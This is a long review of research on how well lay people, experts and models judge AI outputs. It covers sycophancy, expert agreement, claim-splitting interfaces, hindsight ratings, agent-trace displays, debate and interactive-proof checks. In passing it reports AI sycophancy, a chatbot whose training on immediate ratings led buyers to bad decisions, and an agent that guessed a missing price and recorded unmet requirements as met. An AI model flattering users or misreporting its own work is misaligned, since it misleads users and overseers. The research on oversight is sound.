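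METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger, because the trial missed some of the work on which AI helped most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others refused to take part. Some worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to record how long a task took. The developers' preference for AI may well have been justified, but it made the benefit harder for METR to measure.

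Reports of very large benefits still need checking. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI may let a researcher quickly build an interactive chart that the project barely needed.

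METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the earlier mistake, which may have made their estimates more accurate or may have led them to overcorrect.

Trust in AI can also make people more satisfied without making their work better. In Ma and colleagues' study of 20 professionals who analysed data with an AI agent, those who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their results (correlation 0.68) and more satisfied with using AI (0.53). But the researchers did not grade their work as significantly more complete or valid. A satisfaction rating from these participants would have partly measured their earlier trust in AI.

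### Learning and control over one's own work

A student who finishes an exercise with AI may not be able to solve the next problem alone. Ma and colleagues found a similar gap at work, where two designers submitted every required part of a task but scored zero on questions about how their own models worked. They would have struggled to correct or extend their analysis.

Ma and colleagues cite a study in which students who asked AI for explanations or guidance got higher exam grades than students who asked it for the full solution. Better students may also be more likely to ask for explanations, so this does not show that asking for them improved the grades. Researchers could test this better by randomly assigning students to an AI tutor that explains or one that gives answers, collecting their ratings after the lesson, and giving them an exam without AI weeks later.

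*HumanAgencyBench* tested 25 AI models with simulated students who asked for guidance without the solution. The typical reply explained how to reach the answer and then stated it, and the models averaged only 33.5% on encouraging learning. A student with homework due in an hour might still give such a reply a thumbs-up.

The benchmark also covers other ways an assistant can support people's control over their lives, such as asking what they mean before acting and leaving important decisions to them. The crowd workers who rated these qualities had low agreement. The researchers suspected that the workers lacked time or knowledge of the subject, but the workers may also have had different views of what was desirable. For example, an experienced user may prefer an assistant that makes a reasonable guess to one that stops to ask a question.

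### Are users entitled to decide what helps them?

Someone who wants comfort and gets it has not necessarily made a mistake. Adults choose their own friends and advisers, including ones who tell them what they want to hear. A developer that ignores ratings for the sake of users' later interests may be replacing users' values with its own. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the participants who chose the agreeing AI liked feeling understood, and they could judge that well for themselves. Most did not claim that it gave the most objective advice.

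Users may also be better at discounting flattery than critics expect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, on matters such as investing, giving money away and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning.

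In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the AI brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected it to push them further apart. The AI also made participants slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect AI to take their side and allow for this, while still learning from the information it gives them.

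With a more sycophantic version of the AI, people's choices converged less, and participants rated it less useful and less enjoyable. Together with Naveed and Fain's results, this suggests that users like about as much agreement as current models already offer. They rate a much less agreeable model lower, but gain little from a more agreeable one.

These results are reassuring for decisions like the ones in the experiment, but less so for a quarrel, where a user may leave out facts that count against them and the AI can't ask the other person. Closer agreement between people is also not always an improvement, because two people who want different things may be right to make different choices.

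The argument that users should be free to choose is strongest when a choice is a matter of taste, affects mainly the user, and has consequences the user has seen before. For example, someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year knows how often it guesses wrong about an unclear request. If they still prefer guesses to clarifying questions, a developer has little reason to overrule them.

The case for trusting users' ratings is weaker on questions of fact. The developers in METR's first trial were entitled to keep using AI even if it slowed them down, perhaps because they found the work more pleasant. But they were wrong about how long the work took, and their reports would have misled a company that paid for AI to save time.

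Other people may bear the consequences too. If a chatbot persuades a user that her sister spoiled the wedding out of jealousy, the sister may lose a relationship, though she had no say in the rating. Ratings that train a model also affect its other users. Someone who gives a chatbot a high rating for agreeing with them after a bad day may help train a model that later agrees with a person suffering from delusions.

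People's preferences can also conflict. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what support they wanted with a personal problem, they valued understanding and validation much more from friends and family than from AI, but valued information about equally from both. Yet in the later experiment, most people chose the AI that agreed with them, often because it made them feel understood. People may describe an ideal in advance that they don't really live by, or choose an AI afterwards more because the conversation was pleasant than because they have thought it through. It isn't clear which preference is truer, but a model trained on clicks learns only from the choices people make after the conversation.

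## Do experts judge the same tasks better?

Developers can pay specialists to rate outputs instead of lay people, but this helps only when judging the output takes expertise, such as spotting errors in code. If nothing in the output indicates the right verdict, specialists have no more evidence than lay people do.

In the lens model, training can improve G and Rs. G is how closely the weight a judge gives each cue matches the cue's real importance, and Rs is how consistent the judge is. Training can't change Re, the predictability of the task. Suppose a lay person has a G of 0.3 and an Rs of 0.7, an expert has 0.9 for both, and neither notices anything beyond the weighted sum of the cues.

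| Judge | Accuracy when Re = 0.9 | Accuracy when Re = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lay person | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Expert | 0.73 | 0.16 |

Expertise adds 0.54 to accuracy on the predictable task but only 0.12 on the unpredictable one.

### Experts and students in 31 studies

*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) combined 31 studies in which 1,055 professionals and students made judgements on 49 tasks. It left out studies in which people learned during the task whether they were right, because professionals often don't find this out in their daily work. The table shows the average correlation between judgements and outcomes.

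| Field | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.40 | no studies |
| Business | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Education | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Psychology | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Other | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| All fields | 0.37 | 0.40 |

After correction for unreliable measurements, the overall figures were 0.47 for experts and 0.46 for students. An earlier meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth, which did not separate the fields, linked expertise with lower accuracy.

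The experts and students mostly judged different things, so this doesn't show that training is useless. In business, some of the experts predicted investment returns or which life insurance salesmen would succeed, while students in one study forecast sales with a correlation of 0.98. Only Stewart and colleagues' study of weather forecasts compared experts and students directly, and it had two of each. Kaufmann and colleagues advise caution for this reason.

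Three of the psychology studies come closer to a fair comparison. Each gave people 19 pieces of information about each of 40 psychiatric patients and asked them to predict who would be violent in the first week after admission. The correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.12 for a group of psychologists and psychiatrists, 0.18 for social workers and 0.24 for students. The groups were too small to rank by accuracy, but none predicted well.

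It is harder to say why. In the four studies of psychology experts, two of which were about these patients, Re averaged 0.80 and G only 0.17. The high Re doesn't show whether the experts misused the information in the cues or the cues held too little information, because a formula with 19 cues and only 40 patients can fit the outcomes well by chance. Even if none of the cues were related to violence, we would expect an Re of about √(19/39), or 0.70. A high Re is good evidence that a task is predictable only when there are many more cases than cues.

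The experts' one apparent advantage was consistency. Their Rs averaged 0.83, compared with 0.71 for students. Consistency matters most when a developer relies on a single judge. Averaging many lay ratings already removes much of the inconsistency, so a developer who does that needs experts mainly for a better G.

### Doctors with different amounts of experience

Experts should be well placed to judge answers to medication questions, since many of these questions have a definite answer. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT 3.5, a version now long out of date, against a hospital's drug information centre in Hannover, Germany. Both answered the same 70 questions, which health professionals, nearly all of them doctors, had sent to the centre. Three doctors then compared the unlabelled answers and reported any that contained factual errors.

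| Evaluator | Errors reported in ChatGPT's answers | Errors reported in the centre's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner (1 year of experience) | 32 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Advanced (4 years) | 23 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Expert (23 years) | 39 of 70 | 12 of 70 |

All three preferred the centre's answer at least 68 times out of 70, so they agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better (alpha 0.94). They agreed much less on whether a particular answer contained an error (alpha 0.49). The beginner and the expert reported similar numbers of errors in ChatGPT's answers, but often in different answers. The advanced doctor reported fewer errors than the beginner, despite having more experience.

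Krichevsky and colleagues think the counts reflect expertise. The expert probably caught more real errors, but nobody checked the evaluators' reports against an independent reference. A stricter standard would also produce more reports, and the evaluators' comments show that they sometimes counted an omission as an error.

A stricter standard can change an evaluator's judgments a lot, even when the evaluator knows no more about the subject. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests how well language models judge research proposals. With ordinary instructions, Llama 3.3 recognised only 5.4% of the unsound proposals and all of the sound ones. With instructions to be more aggressive, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones.

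The doctors could almost always tell which answers came from ChatGPT, so they may have checked those answers more closely, which also weakens the comparison.

Some of the errors show what medical knowledge adds. ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. A doctor would probably notice this at once, but a lay reader who had never heard of Actrapid would have no reason to doubt it. The study had no lay evaluators, but lay readers in Shekar and colleagues' study accepted 87% of the less accurate medical answers they saw. The pattern was similar in data analysis, where the only two participants in Ma and colleagues' study who noticed or avoided label leakage were data scientists.

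The doctors' expertise did not extend to judging writing. When they scored language quality, they agreed less than they would have by chance (alpha −0.16). The beginner typically gave ChatGPT's language 4 out of 5, the advanced doctor 5 and the expert 3.

### Judging empathic replies

Comforting someone takes no technical knowledge, so it is less obvious what an expert would add. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares how three experts, crowd workers and language models rated 200 text conversations about personal problems, using 21 questions from four rating schemes. People had written the supportive replies, but a developer could ask the same questions about a chatbot's replies.

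The experts' agreement varied widely between questions, as these five examples show.

| What the experts judged | Median agreement (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|
| How much practical advice the reply gives | 0.77 |
| Whether it explores the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 |
| How far it encourages the person to say more | 0.69 |
| How far it uses paraphrase to show understanding | 0.43 |
| Whether it communicates an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.29 |

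Experts can point to advice or a question in the text, but they have to interpret a reply to decide whether it communicates understanding, and their interpretations differ. In Chi and colleagues' study, the clinicians' agreement on endorsement was 0.40, close to the bottom of this range.

The experts agreed with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro about as much as they agreed with one another (medians of 0.60 and 0.58). The crowd workers were less reliable. When experts agreed with one another on a question, they also tended to agree with Gemini on it (correlation 0.67), but they were hardly more likely to agree with the crowd (0.17).

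That second figure suggests that the crowd's errors were not just random. If crowd workers had judged as the experts did but made more mistakes, they would have agreed with the experts less overall, but still most on the clearest questions. They may have understood some questions differently, or some groups of workers may have taken more care than others, since the four schemes came with different sets of conversations.

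The experts' agreement doesn't show that they were right. Under one scheme, they judge whether a reply would make the other person feel understood, but that person can judge this better than three experts can. Kumar and colleagues treat expert agreement as a benchmark for reliability without assuming that the experts' answers are true.

### Choosing between research proposals

Researchers who judge a proposal must predict the results of work nobody has done, so they find out late, and often never, whether they were right. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score proposals from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in answer to questions about safety research. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

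Baig and colleagues then checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the pair who had not been in the same discussion, where guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
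| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It appeared to help only when the researchers were strongly confident. After discussion, they were that confident in less than a fifth of the comparisons. That figure comes from fewer than 20 comparisons.

For the final test, the researchers kept 92 pairs on which someone had been strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. They estimated that another researcher would agree with that person's choice 77% of the time. In most pairs, different people had scored the two proposals, so the estimate may compare one person's score for the first with another person's score for the second. Agreement was 83% for the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals.

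The 77% is therefore the rate at which experts agree about unusually clear cases. On ordinary pairs, these researchers agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have agreed with lay people choosing at random. This fits the earlier prediction that experts are only slightly better than lay people at judging how promising research is, although no lay people took the test.

A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The researchers might also have agreed more if they'd had a day for each proposal.

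The best language model in the test, Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen answers 60% of the time, give or take roughly 10 percentage points. Most of the other models' results were indistinguishable from guessing.

Part of the gap comes from a difference in criteria. The researchers were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question. The models received the same instructions, but for pairs of proposals that answered the same question, 42% of their explanations still relied on this criterion, and hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points. A low score on *TASTE* therefore shows that a model disagrees with these researchers, not necessarily that it has poor judgement about research.

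### What is a reference judgement when experts disagree?

The recorded discussions between the researchers show why they disagreed. In 32% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal or did not know about earlier work, or both had found the text confusing. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they weighed or combined qualities such as importance and novelty differently. The rest had other causes, including uncertainty about how far the proposal answered the question.

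What a reference judgement means depends on why the experts disagree. If one expert misread the text, rereading it can correct the mistake. If the experts expect different results from an experiment, there may be a right answer, but someone has to run the experiment to find it. If one expert cares more about novelty and another about importance, there is no right answer until somebody decides how much each criterion should count.

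Even where there is a right answer, disagreement limits what a score can show. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two experts independently choose it with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement of 77% then implies that each expert is right about 87% of the time, and 53% implies about 62%. If one expert's choices are the reference in the first case, an evaluator who always chose the better proposal would still appear wrong about 13% of the time. Some of the error that studies attribute to lay evaluators may likewise come from mistakes in the reference. If the experts share mistakes, their real accuracy is lower than these figures, because shared mistakes also count as agreement.

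Developers still need a single answer to score against. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges from expert judgements, arrives at one. A senior expert settles ordinary disagreements, and if experts keep disagreeing about a standard, the company rewrites it. When reasonable experts differ more deeply, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary. A five-to-four vote produces the same label as a unanimous one, and anyone who sided with the four counts as wrong. Recording the share of votes each answer received would avoid this.

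Goldfarb and colleagues, who have a commercial interest in the value of experts, slightly overstate the case for them. They cite work by Kahneman and Klein and by Shanteau on the conditions that make expertise reliable, and suggest that important tasks in intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may meet those conditions. But Shanteau listed intelligence analysts and court judges among the poor performers. Some of their tasks may still meet the conditions, but showing this would require evidence for each task.

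Another approach is to use more than one reference. *SoundnessBench* compares the models' verdicts both with labels based on conference reviewers' scores and with new judgements by experts who saw only the proposal. It also plans to analyse separately the proposals on which the two references agree. Using only those proposals makes the labels more trustworthy but, like the filtering in *TASTE*, leaves out many of the cases that are hard to judge.

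### Lay error or different taste?

Mistakes are especially hard to tell from preferences when people judge fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty and colleagues had people compare short passages in the style of award-winning authors without knowing whether a trained writer or an AI had written them. When the AI worked from a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, while lay readers' preferences were mixed. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, the experts favoured the AI's passages, and lay readers also shifted towards them.

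The experts were evidently responding to something in the text, not just rejecting AI. But this doesn't make the lay readers' first preferences wrong. *DesignTaste* (2026) mentions a common way to assess creative work, which is to have people who know the field judge it independently. If those judges agree, they share a standard, but other readers don't have to adopt it.

One way to tell a lay reader's error from a difference in taste is to point out what the reader missed and see whether their rating changes. Suppose a character loses her left hand in the second chapter and ties her shoelaces with both hands in the fifth. A reader who overlooked this and lowers their rating when someone points it out made a mistake by their own standards. If a professional says that a metaphor is stale and the reader still enjoys it, they differ in taste. This test isn't perfect, because some readers will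 change their rating only out of respect for the professional.

Unlike random errors, differences in taste should also be stable. *TIGER* (2026) offers a way to check this, though for research ideas rather than stories, because it compares reward models trained on different researchers' ratings. The model trained on one researcher's ratings predicted 76.6% of that researcher's choices correctly, while the model trained on a second researcher's ratings predicted 74.7% of them. For the second researcher's choices, the figures were 80.0% for the model trained on their own ratings and 74.6% for the other. If the two had differed only through random error, both models should have predicted each researcher's choices about equally well. The model trained on a researcher's own ratings did slightly better in both cases, which suggests that each researcher had some lasting preferences but that they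 shared most of what the models learned.

Professionals may also dislike a story because they have read many others like it. A twist can surprise someone new to it and bore an editor who has seen a model use it fifty times, and neither is mistaken about their own experience. But if the model is trained on first-time readers' choices, it may use the twist even more often, and those readers will eventually get bored with it too.

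## Can a task be changed so that lay evaluators can judge it?

A developer who doesn't want to hire experts or have another model do the rating can try to change the task. Based on Shanteau's list, the developer could split the judgement into parts, supply the missing outcome or make the fault visible. Critics of the list suspect that these features are only by-products of a mature field, in which case adding one would make little difference. Researchers have now added several of these features to tasks that involve rating AI output.

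### Splitting answers into claims

DxHF, a rating interface built by Shi and colleagues, uses GPT‑4 to split every sentence of an answer into short claims that contain one piece of information each. Suppose a sentence describes an actor who has also written and directed two short films and is now developing his first feature. GPT‑4 splits it into four claims, about his acting, his writing, his directing and the new film. Shi and colleagues instruct GPT‑4 to keep the original wording, so that people judge the answer and not a paraphrase.

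A second model then scores how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the screen shows less relevant claims in paler grey. Finally, the program finds claims with similar meanings in the two answers, draws a line between them and labels the line with a keyword. The full answers stay on the screen, and evaluators can hide the claims.

The lines spare evaluators some of the matching they would otherwise do in their heads. A claim without a line may show that one answer includes something the other leaves out, but splitting can't reveal an omission that both answers share.

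Shi and colleagues asked 160 people to compare five pairs of answers on an ordinary screen and five with DxHF, an interface that breaks answers into individual claims. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3% with DxHF, and each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average. Among the 138 participants who were less than fully certain of their choices, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points. People who feel sure probably benefit less from seeing the claims.

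If three people used the ordinary screen, each with an independent 61.6% chance of being right, their majority would be right about 67% of the time. DxHF therefore helped about as much as tripling the number of evaluators would, at a much lower cost.

But accuracy here means agreement with earlier crowd workers, and Shi and colleagues removed questions that needed professional knowledge, such as how a rock turns into a crystal. The study suggests that splitting reduces slips on ordinary questions, but it doesn't show that lay evaluators would notice a wrong drug dose if it appeared on a separate line.

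A smaller study tested which part of the design helps. Thirty-six people each made three comparisons with the full version, three with a version without the lines and three with a version without the shading. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full version, 65.7% without the lines and 63.0% without the shading. The largest gap amounts to four of the 108 comparisons made with each version, which is too small to show which part helps.

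As its designers acknowledge, DxHF is also unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence, because these are properties of the whole text. A message of condolence can be cold even if every claim in it is unobjectionable. One participant warned that people who analyse the claims may never read the answer from start to finish.

### Parts that stay hard

Splitting a judgement into parts helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that some may not be. In their example from AI safety research, a reviewer deciding whether a new model is safe might have to judge how much an experiment on a different model reveals about it. That question is narrower than the original, but experts may disagree about it just as much.

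Splitting a judgment about medical advice into smaller questions only partly helps lay evaluators. Judging whether a reply is safe for a particular patient requires checking at least whether the drug exists, whether the dose matches the leaflet, and whether anything in the patient's message should have changed the advice. A lay person with the leaflet can check the first two, but the third takes nearly as much medical knowledge as judging the reply's safety as a whole.

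Someone must also put the parts back together, and they can make mistakes in doing so even if every part was judged correctly. Suppose ten research papers each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be 10% or more. Similarly, an evaluator might check five claims against five websites without realising that all five sites copied the same press release.

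Small errors in judging the parts also add up. If an evaluator judges each step of an argument correctly 95% of the time and rejects the argument whenever a step looks wrong, they would reject a valid 20-step argument 64% of the time. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

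### Rating after the outcome

In an ordinary rating task, an evaluator who has just chosen a television with a chatbot's help has to predict whether it will suit them, and the chatbot's claims influence that prediction. Liang and colleagues propose hindsight simulation, which removes the need to predict. After the evaluator chooses, a language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution. The evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing this outcome.

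The simulation must not depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so that the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by making a false promise. An inaccurate simulation still adds errors to the ratings, and if those errors are consistent, the chatbot will learn them in training.

In hindsight simulation, evaluators see the outcome before they rate, so they don't need to learn which signs to trust. Weather forecasters, by contrast, do need that skill, and they develop it through feedback on outcomes over many days.

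The ratings used in training came from a language model playing the shopper, but Liang and colleagues tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people. Participants had to find a product with a certain feature. They could ask about the feature or the price, then either bought something or left, and immediately rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether their product had the feature, rated the chatbot again and chose whether to keep or return the product.

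| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen no meaningful difference between the two chatbots, although one led people to much worse decisions. Immediate ratings correlated with the real value of people's decisions for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not detectably for the other. A rating task can therefore become easier when the model is more honest.

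Some of the benefit carried over to other subjects. A model trained with hindsight only on shopping averaged 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up information, where higher is better. The original model averaged 0.44, and the version trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.43.

Shopping suits this method unusually well because the researchers had a table of every product's features and could look up the outcome. No such table exists for advice to leave a job, so a language model would have to guess how the next two years would go, and it might make the same mistakes as the chatbot that gave the advice. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. When real outcomes are known quickly, a developer could wait and ask for the rating then, for example after a parcel arrives.

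Even evaluators who see real outcomes can miss some errors. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a suitable product never found out. Similarly, Hogarth's personnel manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed.

### Making an agent's work visible

When an AI agent uses a web browser for someone, the user sees the final answer but not necessarily how the agent reached it, so developers often display a record of the agent's steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether such displays help people find errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, but the tasks required only everyday knowledge.

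In the first study, participants used an existing display that lists every action alongside screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed. The estimate was in the record, but participants found the record long and repetitive.

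The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants correctly judged 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. (For some tasks, "insufficient information" also counted as a correct judgment.) Each display came with different tasks, so this ranking is tentative.

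Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. For example, opening an aquarium's website, finding the prices and multiplying is a sound plan for pricing a visit, even if the agent copied the wrong price. These participants seem to have judged whether the plan made sense instead of whether the answer was right, which is harder to judge.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full record, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one. When participants correctly identified an error, they took an average of 271 seconds with the old display and 230 seconds with the new one.

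The small rise in accuracy came entirely from participants accepting two more right answers. Each display received 48 judgements, so the percentages correspond to 35 and 37 correct ones. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

Participants who missed an error were also more confident with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The green ticks beside the requirements may have added to their confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met received a tick. The new display made the agent's account easier to read but gave participants no independent evidence.

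These studies are small, and participants in the last one could use the web to redo the task, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. A checklist based on an independent source might work better.

The list of assumptions is the most promising part for lay evaluators. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. In the first study, only two of the 12 participants noticed this. Users know where they live, so they can correct such an assumption without training if they see that the agent made it.

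### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can make an answer easier to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025 preprint; published in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) tested this with 623 people without medical training. They looked at 12 photos of skin and decided, with and without help from an AI system, whether each showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The AI was right about ten photos and wrong about two.

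Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and how confident it was. Others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The table shows how the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Help from the AI | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Important areas of the photo highlighted | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photos shown | +10.9 | −17.0 |
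| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The kinds of help that did the most good when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. We would expect this if the explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell when to follow it. People also trusted written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. One of these explanations presented an unusual but harmless mole as matching the signs of melanoma.

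Because the AI was right about most of the photos, written explanations still raised overall accuracy the most, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. If people reacted the same way to a less reliable AI, a written explanation would still be better than the prediction alone as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A patient might reasonably accept lower accuracy when the AI is wrong in exchange for higher accuracy overall, but a developer who collects ratings to find a model's errors should care more about the right-hand column, where written explanations reduced accuracy the most.

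Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, and wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. However, the doctors had the harder task of naming the disease in a photo without a list of options. Their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to change.

When 320 medical students did the same task as the doctors, they relied on the AI more, which is better evidence that expertise protects people. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, the lead author suggests this is because experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, while for less experienced people it may become part of the evidence that convinces them.

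The doctors' resistance also depended on when they saw the AI's output. When they saw its prediction and written explanation before giving their own answer, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. The order made no detectable difference to their final accuracy. Still, a developer can easily have evaluators record their own verdict before showing them any help from a model, then compare it with their later verdict to see how often the help changed their minds.

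### Critiques and debates

An explanation gives reasons for an answer, while a critique lists possible flaws in it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. They also cite a 2024 study of fact-checking in which explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. A critique can also mislead, by persuading an evaluator that a sound answer is flawed.

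Debate gives the judge arguments on both sides. In the version Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend different answers to a question, and a person or weaker model picks the winner. Proponents hope that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in a wrong answer will recognise it when the other debater points it out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early tests of debate, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate at answering questions about a text. In 2023, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser when only the debaters could read the text. In 2024, making the debaters more persuasive improved results in the same kind of setting. But another study that year found that when the debaters had no private information,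 debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly. People wrote the arguments in the 2022 and 2023 experiments, so only the 2024 ones tested debates between language models, and those models are now out of date.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger test with 507 people and a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only paid for exploratory research. Each person chose an answer, read one debate and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate could be 600 words long.

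| Kind of help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between two models | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 57.6% after a debate. The improvement was statistically significant, but the final accuracy could still be the result of guessing, because there were only two answers to choose from and the percentages correspond to a group of only 92 people. If the debate had merely confused the judges and they had then picked at random, their accuracy would also have risen towards 50%.

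The comparison with a single adviser is uncertain too. The debate group started with lower accuracy, so it had more room to improve, and the nine-point difference in final scores could be due to chance with groups of this size. The weighted vote, in which some judges' answers count for more, gives clearer evidence that debate can help people reach the right answer.

Like DxHF, debate helped most when judges were unsure at the start. Judges who were very confident after the debate were more often right, so a developer could give their verdicts more weight.

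Judges may not have learned much about the wider subject from the debate. When Carro and colleagues tested them on a related question that the debate had not covered, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not statistically significant. A developer may therefore need a separate debate for each important claim.

### How many checks are enough?

A debate judge decides whether an argument is convincing, so a wrong but persuasive argument can win. Zhang and colleagues propose counting passed checks instead. They borrow from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a weak verifier tests the claim of a powerful but untrusted prover by asking it questions. In their version, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person.

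Suppose an organiser wants to check a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. She lists every requirement, such as no overlap between sessions with the same speaker. She then repeatedly picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She rejects the claim if a check fails and accepts it if enough checks pass, without treating the model's arguments as evidence.

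How many checks she needs depends on two probabilities.

- q is the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim.
- c is the lowest chance that the person performs a check correctly.

A false claim is sure to fail a check if the check exposes the fault and the person performs it correctly. In the worst case, every check that the person gets wrong passes. The chance that a false claim passes one check is therefore at most

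1 − c(1 − q)

and the chance that it passes n such checks is at most this number multiplied by itself n times. A true claim passes if the person performs all n checks correctly and the model always supplies adequate information. If the model never fails to do so, a true claim has at least a cⁿ chance of acceptance. The table shows what this means for a person who wants to accept no more than 5% of false claims.

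| Chance that a correct check passes a false claim (q) | Chance that the person checks correctly (c) | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 99% | 99% | 302 | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 332 | almost 0% |

Extra checks protect against false claims, but each one also adds a chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim. A person who gets one check in ten wrong may reject almost half of all true claims after six checks.

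The bottom two rows apply to a schedule with 100 requirements and a single conflict, which a random check has a 1% chance of finding. Checking the whole list once works better. It takes 100 checks, and a person who checks correctly 90% of the time would miss the conflict at most 10% of the time. Random checks are more useful when a false claim would fail many of them.

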